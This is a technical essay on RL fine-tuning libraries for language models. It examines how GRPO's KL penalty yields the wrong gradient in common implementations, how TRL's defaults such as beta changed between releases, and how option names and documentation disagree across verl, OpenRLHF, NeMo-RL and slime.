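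Two failed runs on one small model don't refute the method, but they suggest that reducing the disagreement is worth trying before correcting for it. Other ways to reduce the disagreement include making both programs use the same sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, and using calculation routines that always add numbers in the same order. With these routines, vLLM can match the training software exactly, though in November 2025 it was still considerably slower in that mode.

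## The KL penalty: a correct formula with the wrong gradient

The paper, documentation and code all give the same formula for GRPO's KL penalty. Training still does not optimize the stated objective, because differentiating that formula in PyTorch gives the wrong gradient.

In version 0.2.1 of NeMo-RL, for instance, the comments in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* (2025) give the objective as a reward term minus beta times the divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is estimated with an approximation by the AI researcher John Schulman. The code implements this formula. Hugging Face describes TRL's penalty similarly. Both descriptions are correct but don't mention the gradient.

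### Three estimates and two places to put them

The penalty is meant to limit the divergence

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

An exact calculation would need every response the model could write, so libraries estimate it from the responses they have sampled. Three estimates are in common use. With $\delta = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a sampled response $y$, they are

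$$k_1 = -\log\delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log\delta .$$

The k1 estimate is the definition without the average. It is unbiased, meaning correct on average, but noisy. It is negative for any response that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model. The k3 estimate adds $\delta - 1$, which averages zero over the policy's responses, so k3 is also unbiased. It is never negative, and it is less noisy than k1 when the two models are close. The k2 estimate is biased. GRPO's penalty, $D_{i,t}$ in the earlier formula, is k3 applied to each token.

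A library can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts beta times k1 from the reward, which PyTorch doesn't differentiate. GRPO adds k3 to the loss, which PyTorch does differentiate. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Kezhao Liu et al., 2026) traces this choice to k3's reputation as an unbiased, low-noise estimate. The paper objects that these are properties of the estimate's value, while training uses only its gradient.

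### What differentiation leaves out

The policy's weights affect the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for each response, and they change how often the policy writes each response. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,k(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big]}_{\text{from the loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{from the reward}}$$

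A KL estimate in the loss supplies only the first term of the gradient, because the sampled responses are a fixed list of tokens by the time PyTorch differentiates, and the computation doesn't track how the weights affect how often each response is sampled. An estimate in the reward supplies only the second term, because RL multiplies each reward by the gradient of the response's log-probability.

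For k1, the first term is zero. Its gradient is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, and this averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

k1 gives the full correct gradient when it is used in the reward. When it is used in the loss instead, its gradient is only noise and doesn't depend on the reference model.

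For k3 in the loss, the gradient is $(1-\delta)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. The 1 averages out as before, and the rest leaves

$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which is the gradient of the divergence with the two models swapped. The divergence isn't symmetric, so this is a different penalty.

When k2 is used in the loss, its gradient is $-\log\delta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. This is the same term that k1 contributes when it is used in the reward, so k2 gives the correct gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL.

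### An example with two responses

Suppose the model can give only two responses, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The policy has one weight, a logit $z$, with $\pi_\theta(A) = \sigma(z)$. The true divergence is 0.368, and its gradient is

$$\frac{d\,\text{KL}}{dz} = 0.9 \times 0.1 \times \left(\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right) = 0.198 .$$

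The gradient is positive, so a training step lowers $z$ and moves the policy back towards the reference model. The table shows the three estimates and the average gradient each one gives.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Gradient in the loss | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
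| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

With k3 in the loss, the gradient has the right sign but is twice as large as it should be. Putting k3 in the reward instead gives the gradient the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. The values for A and B show why. The policy underuses B, so a working penalty should make B more likely. In the reward, k1 does this by giving B a bonus of 1.609. But k3 is never negative, so B gets a penalty instead, and a much larger one than A gets.

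Adding k3 to both places supplies both terms of the product rule and restores the correct gradient.

k3 is also not guaranteed to be less noisy than k1. In this example, its variance is 0.45, compared with 0.43 for k1. Kezhao Liu and colleagues give a more extreme case with two bell curves, one five times narrower than the other. Over four repetitions, the standard deviation of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 27, while that of k1 stayed close to 0.7.

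### The penalty that k3 applies

The intended divergence penalises the policy for generating text that the reference model rarely generates, whereas the swapped one penalises it for no longer generating text that the reference model often generates. Papers call these reverse and forward KL but differ on which is which. Both are smallest when the policy matches the reference model, so k3 in the loss still pulls the policy towards the reference model.

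*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this is an accident. The term $\delta - 1$ was added only to reduce noise. Because it averages zero, one can multiply it by any number $\lambda$ and the estimate stays unbiased. But all of the penalty's restraint comes from this term, so the gradient from the loss becomes $\lambda$ times that of the swapped divergence. The penalty doubles when $\lambda = 2$ and disappears when $\lambda = 0$.

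The strength of the restraint also differs. Both versions multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ by a coefficient, $-\log\delta$ for the correct gradient and $1-\delta$ for k3 in the loss:

| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Correct coefficient | Coefficient for k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent higher | 0.095 | 0.091 |
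| Half as high | −0.69 | −1.00 |
| A tenth as high | −2.30 | −9.00 |

Near the reference model, the two gradients hardly differ. Further away, k3's correction is too weak for tokens the policy overuses, since its coefficient can never exceed 1, and far too strong for tokens the policy has nearly stopped using. The policy rarely samples those tokens, so the large corrections are infrequent and make the gradient noisy.

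A run trained to convergence would also arrive at a different policy. With rewards $R(y)$, the intended objective has its optimum at $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, normalized to sum to one. With the swapped divergence, the optimum is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - R(y))$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the two-response example, with a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and a $\beta$ of 0.1, B has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at the intended optimum and about 1 in 21 at the swapped one. Language-model training normally stops long before either optimum, so this gap is an upper limit on the effect.

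### Tokens and whole responses

So far, a response has been a single choice. Real responses consist of many tokens, and here Tang and Munos identify a second error, which affects even k2. The divergence between two models over whole responses is a sum over tokens, and each token changes the context for the ones after it. A first token can lead into territory where policy and reference model disagree strongly. The correct gradient makes such a token less likely:

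$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \sum_{s \ge t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s \mid y_{<s})}\right]$$

When the code computes and differentiates the penalty token by token, the gradient includes only the terms with $s = t$ and leaves out each token's effect on later penalties. Subtracting k1 from the reward avoids this, provided that each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens.

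Kezhao Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but only for a response treated as one action. Code that applies k2 to each token separately computes the right gradient at each position but only part of the gradient for the response.

### Experiments by Tang and Munos

Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct among the projects with these problems, along with the pseudocode in the GRPO paper. They first tested the gradients on a choice among 100 options, a problem small enough that the correct answer can be computed exactly. With k1 in the loss, the divergence grew, probably because the noise made the policy drift randomly. With k3 in the loss, it shrank, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with k3 converged to the optimum of the swapped divergence, as the formula predicts.

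With language models, the effect depended on the distance between the policy and its reference model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with a beta of 0.001. The correct gradient and k3 in the loss reached about the same reward for a given divergence, as the coefficient table would suggest for a policy that stays close to its reference.

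The next experiment used the penalty for distillation, in which the 8-billion-parameter model learns to match a 70-billion-parameter reference model. The two models start far apart, and training minimises only the divergence between them. Here k3 made little progress, the correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster. This is the clearest case of harm, but most GRPO users aren't doing distillation.

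### Which configurations collapse

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025, revised March 2026), Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH in verl, with four values of beta from 0.05 to 1. The main runs used one update per batch of rollouts.

| Configuration | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
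| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for some values of beta |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| k3 in the loss | Swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every beta except 0.1, and Qwen's was unstable at two of the four values. The paper's text gives those two values as 0.3 and 1, but a figure caption gives them as 0.1 and 1. Where Qwen's training was stable, it performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected if the penalty adds only noise. When Qwen was trained with four updates per batch instead of one, every run with k1 in the loss collapsed.

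Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and high variance. In the two-response example, the penalty pushes the policy in the wrong direction, which suggests a more direct cause. But this doesn't happen for every pair of policy and reference model, and nobody has checked how often it happened in these runs.

Comparing the two stable configurations is more useful because GRPO specifies k3 in the loss. After 250 steps, k1 in the reward scored higher on all five tests, two in mathematics and three in college-level science. The table gives the average relative improvement over k3 in the loss, with a beta of 0.05 for Qwen.

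| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These are percentages of a score, not percentage points. Oddly, Qwen gained most on subjects it hadn't trained on, while Llama gained most on the subject it had trained on. Shah and colleagues measured the Qwen models' entropy and swapped divergence to find out why k1 did better, but report that neither explains it.

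Part of the advantage may not come from the direction of the gradient. Scores fell under both configurations as beta rose, and the same beta restrains the policy by different amounts in each. If k3 restrained the policy more, a lower beta might close some of the gap. Moving the penalty to the reward also makes it account for whole responses, so the comparison changes two things at once.

In an experiment that comes closer to isolating the gradient, Shah and colleagues trained Qwen for 150 steps with a beta of 0.1 and k3 in both the loss and the reward. This beat k3 in the loss alone and gave the best science scores of any configuration. The two placements worked well together, as the product rule predicts, even though each is wrong alone and one of them ruined every run when used by itself. This is the best evidence that the missing term matters in practice, but it comes from one model and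 one value of beta.

They also trained two Qwen models asynchronously, with a beta of 0.005 and generation up to ten updates behind training. None of the four configurations gives a correct gradient in this setting, but the same two were still stable and the other two were not. Training without a penalty was also unstable, so k3 in the loss was clearly better than no penalty.

### Reasons to doubt that it matters

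According to Pan, a NeMo-RL developer tried the corrected gradient in June 2025, after Tang and Munos had proposed it that month, and withdrew it because it brought no gain. This result is not surprising, since Tang and Munos had also found no gain when the policy stayed close to the reference model.

Kezhao Liu and colleagues even found a slight drop in performance. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models with GRPO and a beta of 0.5, changing only the KL penalty. The table gives average scores on math benchmarks.

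| Penalty | 7 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 30.9 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.0 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 24.1 |

The first two rows are nearly the same, which supports the claim that k1 in the loss doesn't restrain the policy. In the larger model, k1 in the loss also made the policy jump suddenly away from the reference late in training. k2, which gives the correct gradient, kept the policy closest to its reference model but scored slightly lower than k3. Kezhao Liu and colleagues count this closeness and the steadier training as advantages of k2. But at this beta, every working penalty lowered the larger model's score by at least ten points, so a more effective penalty could hardly have improved it. Hugging Face's recipe for reproducing DeepSeek-R1 in TRL uses a beta of 0.001, 500 times smaller.

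These results contradict those of Shah and colleagues less than they seem to. One study corrected the gradient token by token at a very high beta, and the other corrected it for whole responses at a lower beta. k2 and k3 also differ by only 1.8 points for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller. Neither study shows that a correct gradient improves a typical GRPO run, in which beta is 0.001 or zero.

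Many runs now have no KL penalty, as with TRL's default beta of zero, so the gradient error doesn't affect them. Pan found that 4 of 13 technical reports on large open models had removed the term. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows an Open Instruct run with a beta of zero and describes it as healthy. The reward climbs during the run, while the KL divergence rises and then fluctuates.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call k3 in the loss a fault. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the direction of the divergence as one of several design choices and works out which weighting each choice needs. Tang and Munos, who discuss an earlier version of that work, insist that the common implementation is a bug. A developer could reasonably choose to penalise the swapped divergence, but NeMo-RL's comments state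 the other one as the objective, so in that library at least, the swap was not a documented choice.

### What the libraries have changed

The 2026 fix made the corrected gradient standard in NeMo-RL without adding an option. Pan's program tracks methods by their option names, so it did not detect the fix. The code cites the paper by Tang and Munos, and the fix turned up only in a search for such citations. A user who compares configuration files from before and after the fix would also miss it.

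TRL corrects the gradient with an importance weight, a method from the DeepSeek-V3.2 model. The weight is the token-by-token ratio from the GRPO loss, $w = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, and it multiplies k3. Its obvious purpose is to allow for rollouts from a slightly older policy. But it also has a gradient of its own:

$$\nabla_\theta (w\,k_3) = w\,\nabla_\theta k_3 + w\,k_3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

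The second part is the term that differentiation leaves out. On the first update after sampling, every weight is 1, so the penalty's value is unchanged, but the average gradient in the two-response example falls from 0.400 to the correct 0.198.

This works only if PyTorch differentiates the weight. NeMo-RL 0.2.1 already had an option to multiply k3 by a similar weight, with vLLM's probability in the denominator, but the code called `detach()` on it. That call makes PyTorch treat the weight as a constant, though the formula on paper stays the same. The option therefore corrected the value of the estimate, but the gradient was still that of the swapped divergence.

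Hugging Face's *Paper Index* for version 1.3.0 explicitly sets TRL's correction option, `use_bias_correction_kl`, in the DeepSeek-V3.2 recipe. By October 2026, Pan found that TRL applied the correction by default whenever beta was above zero. The correction weights each token separately, so the gradient still omits a token's effect on later tokens.

OpenRLHF has adopted k2 in the loss, a change Liu links to pull request 797. It can also put k1 in the reward, as can verl and SkyRL, another RL library. Shah and colleagues list the settings for all three. In verl, a user has to turn on `use_kl_in_reward` and set `kl_penalty` to `kl`. verl's GRPO instructions recommend putting the penalty in the loss, so a user who follows them won't get this configuration. A fourth library, prime-rl, seems to have removed the KL term from its loss.

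Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can magnify the KL penalty when k1 is moved to the reward. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, their rewards differ only by their KL penalties, and the division turns even tiny differences into full-sized advantages. In an example from Kezhao Liu and colleagues, which isn't specific to KL penalties, four rewards that differ by 0.00002 become advantages of 0.87 and −0.87. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem because the RL methods they used don't divide by the standard deviation. Anyone who copies their penalty into standard GRPO should probably turn off that division as well.

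## Option names and defaults that change between releases

In TRL's GRPO trainer, the default for beta, the coefficient of the KL penalty, was 0.04 in early 2025 and is now zero. A script that leaves beta unset therefore loses the KL penalty when TRL is upgraded across that change, even if the script itself stays the same. Any error in the penalty's gradient also stops affecting the run, because the penalty is no longer applied.

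Options in these libraries change often. Pan counted 426 times that one of seven RL libraries added an algorithm option, removed one or changed its default. TRL's changes are the easiest to follow because Hugging Face keeps the documentation for old releases online.

### From 0.04 to zero

The change began as a way to save memory. The KL penalty needs a frozen reference model, and until February 2025 TRL loaded one even when beta was zero. In *GRPO*, a pull request to TRL, ingambe (2025) proposed skipping the reference model in that case. The loss would stay the same because the code was already multiplying the penalty by zero.

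A maintainer asked for evidence that GRPO works without the KL term. In response, ingambe ran the documentation's toy example for 15 minutes on eight consumer graphics cards, and the reward rose. The maintainer replied that reward was the wrong thing to watch and suggested reading the model's responses during a long run on real data. Next, ingambe trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on math problems but didn't have the hardware for a long run. The change was merged into TRL on 18 February.

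ingambe's argument was that gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down when its norm exceeds a limit, can restrain the policy instead of the KL penalty. The two experiments used limits of 0.2 and 0.1. TRL's default limit is 1.0, so neither experiment tested the combination that later became the default, a beta of zero with a limit of 1.0.

Ten days after the merge, in issue 2980 on TRL's tracker, a user traced exploding gradients to a beta of zero. A beta of 0.001 was enough to prevent them. The user suggested making the zero setting less prominent in the documentation. The maintainer had suspected that long runs might behave oddly without the penalty, and accepted a warning that the user drafted.

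Hugging Face's GRPO page from early 2025, for a release around v0.16, included a warning that setting beta (the KL penalty coefficient) to zero saves memory and time but "may be numerically unstable for long training runs". By v0.22.1, around August 2025, Hugging Face had made zero the default and replaced the warning with citations to studies in which training had succeeded without the penalty.

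Within about half a year, a setting with a warning attached became the default. The warning was based on thin evidence from one user's runs. The cited studies are stronger evidence that GRPO can work without the penalty, but they don't show that it is stable with every model and clipping limit.

The size of the penalty suggests how both findings could be right. In the table, the coefficient for each token, $1-\delta$, is multiplied by beta. A typical advantage has a magnitude of about 1, so the penalty is easy to compare with it.

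| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's | Penalty with beta at 0.04 | Penalty with beta at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as high | 0.036 | 0.0009 |
| A tenth as high | −0.36 | −0.009 |
| A hundredth as high | −4.0 | −0.10 |
| A thousandth as high | −40 | −1.0 |

With a beta of 0.001, the penalty is negligible until the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference model still uses. Removing the penalty would barely affect a stable run, but might harm one that was already going wrong. Nobody in the issue tested this explanation.

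### The first formula and the default run

The first loss formula on the early 2025 page averages over each response and includes a KL term. Runs with the default settings computed this loss.

On the v0.22.1 page and in Hugging Face's version from June 2026, the first formula averages over tokens and still includes a KL term. The introduction above it divides GRPO into four steps, one of which is estimating the KL divergence. A default run skips that step. It also makes only one update per batch of rollouts, as TRL did in v0.14.0, so clipping has nothing to do. Without vLLM, the gradient is

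$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i \hat{A}_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t}).$$

The default run is a plain policy gradient with group advantages. It lacks the constraint on the policy that a reader would expect from the formula on the documentation page.

Two notes directly below the formula explain the token-level averaging and the zero beta, give reasons for both, and show how to restore the penalty. Hugging Face also explains that the clipped formula reduces to the simpler one when there is a single update, and its index of papers lists settings closer to the original method. Someone who copies the first formula into a paper without reading the notes, and keeps the defaults, will describe the wrong loss.

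The new defaults also changed what TRL logs. It records the KL divergence only when beta is above zero, so a default run leaves no record of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Even the logged loss means something different. In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the respondent multiplied the run's final KL divergence, 0.00055, by the default beta of 0.04. The result, 0.000022, almost exactly matched the loss that had worried the user. With the later defaults there is no KL term to log, and the reward term no longer cancels, because token-level averaging gives long responses more weight:

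$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i |o_i|\,\hat{A}_i}{\sum_i |o_i|}$$

If a correct response has 10 tokens and an advantage of 1, and a wrong one has 100 tokens and an advantage of −1, the logged loss is 90/110, or 0.82. The loss is positive when short responses do better and negative when long ones do. The forum's explanation was correct for early 2025, but a reader who applies it to a newer release will misread the log.

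### Other changes in TRL

The three GRPO pages differ in many more settings. The table leaves out loss averaging.

| Option | Around v0.16, early 2025 | v0.22.1, around August 2025 | After v1.6.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `beta` | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| `temperature` | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| `top_k` | 50 | `None` (off) | 0 (off) |
| `scale_rewards` | `True` | `"group"` (same effect) | `"group"` |
| `average_tokens_across_devices` | `False` | `True` | `True` |
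| `max_prompt_length` | 512 | 512 | Removed |
| `vllm_mode` | No such option | `server` | `colocate` |
| Pattern that vLLM's output must match | `vllm_guided_decoding_regex` | `vllm_guided_decoding_regex` | `vllm_structured_outputs_regex` |
| Logging each prompt once | No such option | `wandb_log_unique_prompts` | `log_unique_prompts` |

The changes to `temperature` and `top_k` bring the default closer to the GRPO paper. The loss assumes that rollouts are sampled from the policy. With the old settings, the trainer sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens and sharpened their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 10 percent could come up only 8 percent of the time. With the new settings, the trainer samples from the policy's unmodified distribution.

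TRL cut prompts longer than `max_prompt_length` from the left. With a limit of 512 tokens, a 700-token prompt lost its first 188, which may well have contained the instructions. The June 2026 documentation page lists no option that shortens prompts.

TRL inherits `average_tokens_across_devices` from Transformers. A default of this kind can change when the user upgrades Transformers, with no change to TRL at all.

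Release notes record some of the changes between these pages. The table below combines a copy of the v0.12.0 notes, *Major and breaking changes*, with Hugging Face's *Releases*, which covers v0.23.0 to v0.26.2. Those later versions came out between August 2025 and the release of version 1.0 in March 2026.

| Version | What changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12.0 | SFT no longer requires `dataset_text_field` | New default, `"text"` |
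| 0.23.0 | GRPO applies truncated importance sampling when vLLM generates the rollouts, with a limit of 2 | New default |
| 0.24.0 | DPO's `padding_value` gives way to `pad_token_id` | Renamed |
| 0.25.0 | `use_liger_loss` gives way to `use_liger_kernel` | Renamed |
| 0.26.0 | The PPO, KTO, ORPO and CPO trainers, among others, go to `trl.experimental` | Moved |
| 0.26.0 | `dtype` and `device_map` become `"auto"` | New default |

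Renaming an option is usually the safest of these changes, because an old script stops with an error once the old name is gone. A new default raises no error. The `dtype` change appears in a list of fixes, but it can alter the numerical precision of a run, because `"auto"` loads a model in the number format its developers saved it in. Making `dataset_text_field` optional also removed a useful error, so a user who forgets the option now trains on whatever is in the `text` column.

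Some new defaults are harmless. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* for v1.12.0, the default SFT loss is now `chunked_nll`, which computes the same quantity as `nll` with less memory.

The script in Diehl's tutorial, *Training with GRPOTrainer*, sets beta to 0.04, the temperature to 0.9 and the prompt limit to 512, all of which match the early defaults. It doesn't set `loss_type` or `top_k`, so under v0.22.1 it would keep its KL penalty but average the loss over tokens and sample from the whole vocabulary. Under the June 2026 version it should fail at once, because `max_prompt_length` no longer exists. The user can fix that error in a minute, but the run under v0.22.1 would finish and produce a different model than it did under the early defaults.

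The history of TRL's importance sampling correction also explains why the GRPO page mislabels the default. The page's description was accurate when v0.23.0 introduced the correction, because truncation was the default then. By June 2026 the default had become masking, the limit had risen from 2 to 3, and the option that sets it had been renamed from `vllm_importance_sampling_cap` to `vllm_importance_sampling_clip_max`, but the description had not been updated.

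Downstream documentation can also become outdated. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* still lists the old option with its limit of 2. It also gives the typical range of the clipped ratio as −1.2 to 1.2. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, and with the default epsilon the correct range is 0.8 to 1.2.

The default for the corrected KL gradient may have changed more recently. TRL added the option in v0.26.0. The June 2026 page lists it as off by default, but Pan's October study lists it as on. Hugging Face may have changed the default in the four months between them, or Pan may have recorded it incorrectly, as with TRL's importance sampling.

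Hugging Face deliberately spread the breaking changes needed for TRL 1.0 over earlier releases, which made each upgrade easier. But it also means that two papers from 2025 could both report using TRL's default GRPO settings and have used different losses, sampling rules and penalties.

### The same method under different names

Moving a configuration from one library to another is harder than upgrading, because few option names match. Pan's table lists the option names for methods that several libraries share, and it includes slime, the library used to train GLM-4.5.

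| Method | verl | TRL | OpenRLHF | NeMo-RL | slime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher upper clipping limit | `clip_ratio_high` | `epsilon_high` | `eps_clip_low_high` | `ratio_clip_max` | `eps-clip-high` |
| One ratio per response (GSPO) | `gspo` | `importance_sampling_level` | `gspo` | `sequence_level_importance_ratios` | `gspo` |
| Truncated importance sampling | `rollout_is` | `vllm_importance_sampling_correction` | `is_correction` | `truncated_importance_sampling_ratio` | `use_tis` |
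| No division by the standard deviation | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` | `scale_rewards` | `no_std_norm` | Not listed | `disable_grpo_std_normalization` |

Searching for a method by name often fails. TRL supports GSPO, but none of its option names contain "GSPO", so the user has to know to set `importance_sampling_level` to `"sequence"`. Two of the TRL options in the table have "importance sampling" in their names but control different ratios. One ratio compares the current policy with an older one, and the other compares the training software with vLLM.

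The options in the last row also have opposite meanings. A user leaves out the division by turning the option off in verl but on in slime. Someone who translates the option's name but keeps its value gets the reverse of what they wanted, and training still runs normally.

To use GRPO in TRL, a user picks the GRPO trainer, whereas in verl the user has to change the advantage estimator from its PPO default and turn on `use_kl_loss`, which adds a KL penalty to the loss. The penalty's coefficient, `kl_loss_coef`, defaults to 0.001 but has no effect on the loss while `use_kl_loss` is off. A user who only raises the coefficient to 0.04, to match an old TRL run, still trains without a KL penalty in the loss.

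### The same name with different meanings

A shared option name can be more misleading than different names. The clearest case is beta, which has a different role in each of these losses, as setting it to zero shows.

| Loss | Role of beta | Result of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, `sigmoid` | Multiplies the preference margin | The gradient is zero and the model learns nothing |
| DPO trainer, `hinge` | Sets the required margin to $1/\beta$ | The gradient is zero and the model learns nothing |
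| DPO trainer, `ipo` | Sets the target margin to $1/(2\beta)$ | The code divides by zero |
| GRPO | Weights the KL penalty | Training continues without a penalty |

Someone who knows from GRPO that a beta of zero removes the reference model might also set beta to zero in DPO. The loss would then stay at 0.693 for the whole run.

In the first work on RL from human feedback for language models, beta wasn't even a constant. As RLHF Book explains, researchers chose a target divergence, and a controller adjusted beta after each step:

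$$e_t = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K_\beta\, e_t)$$

Here $K_\beta$ sets how fast the controller reacts. If the measured divergence is twice the target, $e_t$ reaches its limit of 0.2 and beta grows. With such a controller, the beta that a paper reports may be only a starting value. TRL still had one in v0.11.4 but later deleted it. Open Instruct now uses a fixed beta of 0.05.

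In TRL, the meaning of `epsilon_high` depends on the loss. For ordinary clipping, Hugging Face cites DAPO's recommendation of 0.28, which lets the ratio rise to 1.28. For CISPO, which limits a token's weight without removing its gradient, the same option sets the limit on the ratio itself, and the recommended value is 5. A user who switches to CISPO but keeps 0.28 would cap every weight well below its normal value of 1.

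### Options that did nothing, or did the wrong thing

Sometimes the name and the default are both correct, but the option doesn't do what the user expects. Hugging Face's release notes mention several such faults in TRL. Most entries are a single line, so readers can tell how long a fault lasted only when the affected feature was new.

TRL announced in v0.23.0, for example, that its SFT trainer now supported the auxiliary loss that mixture-of-experts models need to spread work evenly among their sub-networks. A fix in v0.23.1 is titled "Aux loss is already included in the loss returned by Transformers". TRL had evidently been adding the term a second time, so anyone who turned it on trained with twice the intended weight.

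Another fault involved the temperature and lasted from v0.23.0 until v0.24.0. Judging by the title of the fix, TRL's importance sampling received raw probabilities instead of the temperature-adjusted ones vLLM had sampled from, the same problem Yao and colleagues had found in vLLM.

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.9. vLLM samples the second token with a probability of 0.08 but reports 0.1. If the trainer applies the temperature correctly, the correction gives the token a weight of 0.08/0.1, or 0.8, instead of 1, even though the sampling probabilities in the two programs match. At TRL's newer default temperature of 1.0, the sampling and reported probabilities are the same, so only users who had set another value were affected. Diehl's tutorial sets another value but doesn't enable vLLM.

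The only change in v0.26.2 makes TRL overwrite the generation settings stored with a model. Many developers publish a model with a recommended temperature or `top_k`. Before the fix, some of these values probably affected rollouts even when the TRL configuration specified different ones. The release note doesn't list the affected options or identify the release that introduced the fault.

Other entries are even shorter. In v0.25.0, TRL removed a `max_length` parameter from the code that assembles batches for its process reward trainer, because the code ignored it. In v0.24.0, TRL fixed the handling of `f_divergence_type`, the DPO option that selects how to measure the distance from the reference model. It isn't clear from the entry's title whether DPO users had been getting the wrong divergence, or for how long.

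An example on Hugging Face's GRPO page also contains a silent error. It has two reward functions, one for mathematics prompts and one for programming prompts, and each is supposed to score its own prompts and return `None` for the rest. The dataset labels the programming prompts `"code"`, but the programming function looks for `"coding"`, so it returns `None` for every prompt. Neither function scores the programming prompts, so half of the dataset probably contributes nothing to training. The mistake is on both the early 2025 page and the v0.22.1 page from about five months later.

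Wrong option names in the documentation do less damage. The notes for v0.23.0 list the option `vllm_enable_sleep_mode` as `vllm_sleep_enabled`. On the same two GRPO pages, the launch command for a 70-billion-parameter run passes `--server_ip` to a script that accepts only `--vllm_server_host`. Anyone who copies that command gets an error before training starts, but by then they may have reserved five machines with eight GPUs each.

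## How often documentation and code disagree: what has been counted

Hugging Face's page for TRL's GRPO trainer contained at least one error in early 2025, in August 2025 and in June 2026. But one busy page from one library is a poor sample. Nobody seems to have published a count of disagreements between documentation and code for TRL, verl, OpenRLHF or any other alignment training library. To make such a count, someone would have to list the checkable statements in a release's documentation and compare each with the source code.

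Researchers have counted related things, such as option changes, bug reports and mismatches between papers and code. These counts help narrow down how often documentation and code disagree, but each has a different denominator, and the rate can't be calculated from them.

### The nearest direct count

The closest thing to a direct count comes from general data science software. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries*, looked for documentation that misstates how two or more options interact. Their tool, MPDetector, uses a language model to translate the documentation's descriptions of these interactions into logical conditions. It then runs the code with symbols in place of actual values to find the conditions the code imposes, and checks whether the two sets agree.

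In the statistics library statsmodels, for example, the documentation gave two conditions for a warning, joined by "and", but the code issues the warning if either holds. In scikit-learn, the documentation says that a clustering method ignores the option `gamma` for one setting of `affinity`, but the code also ignores it for two others.

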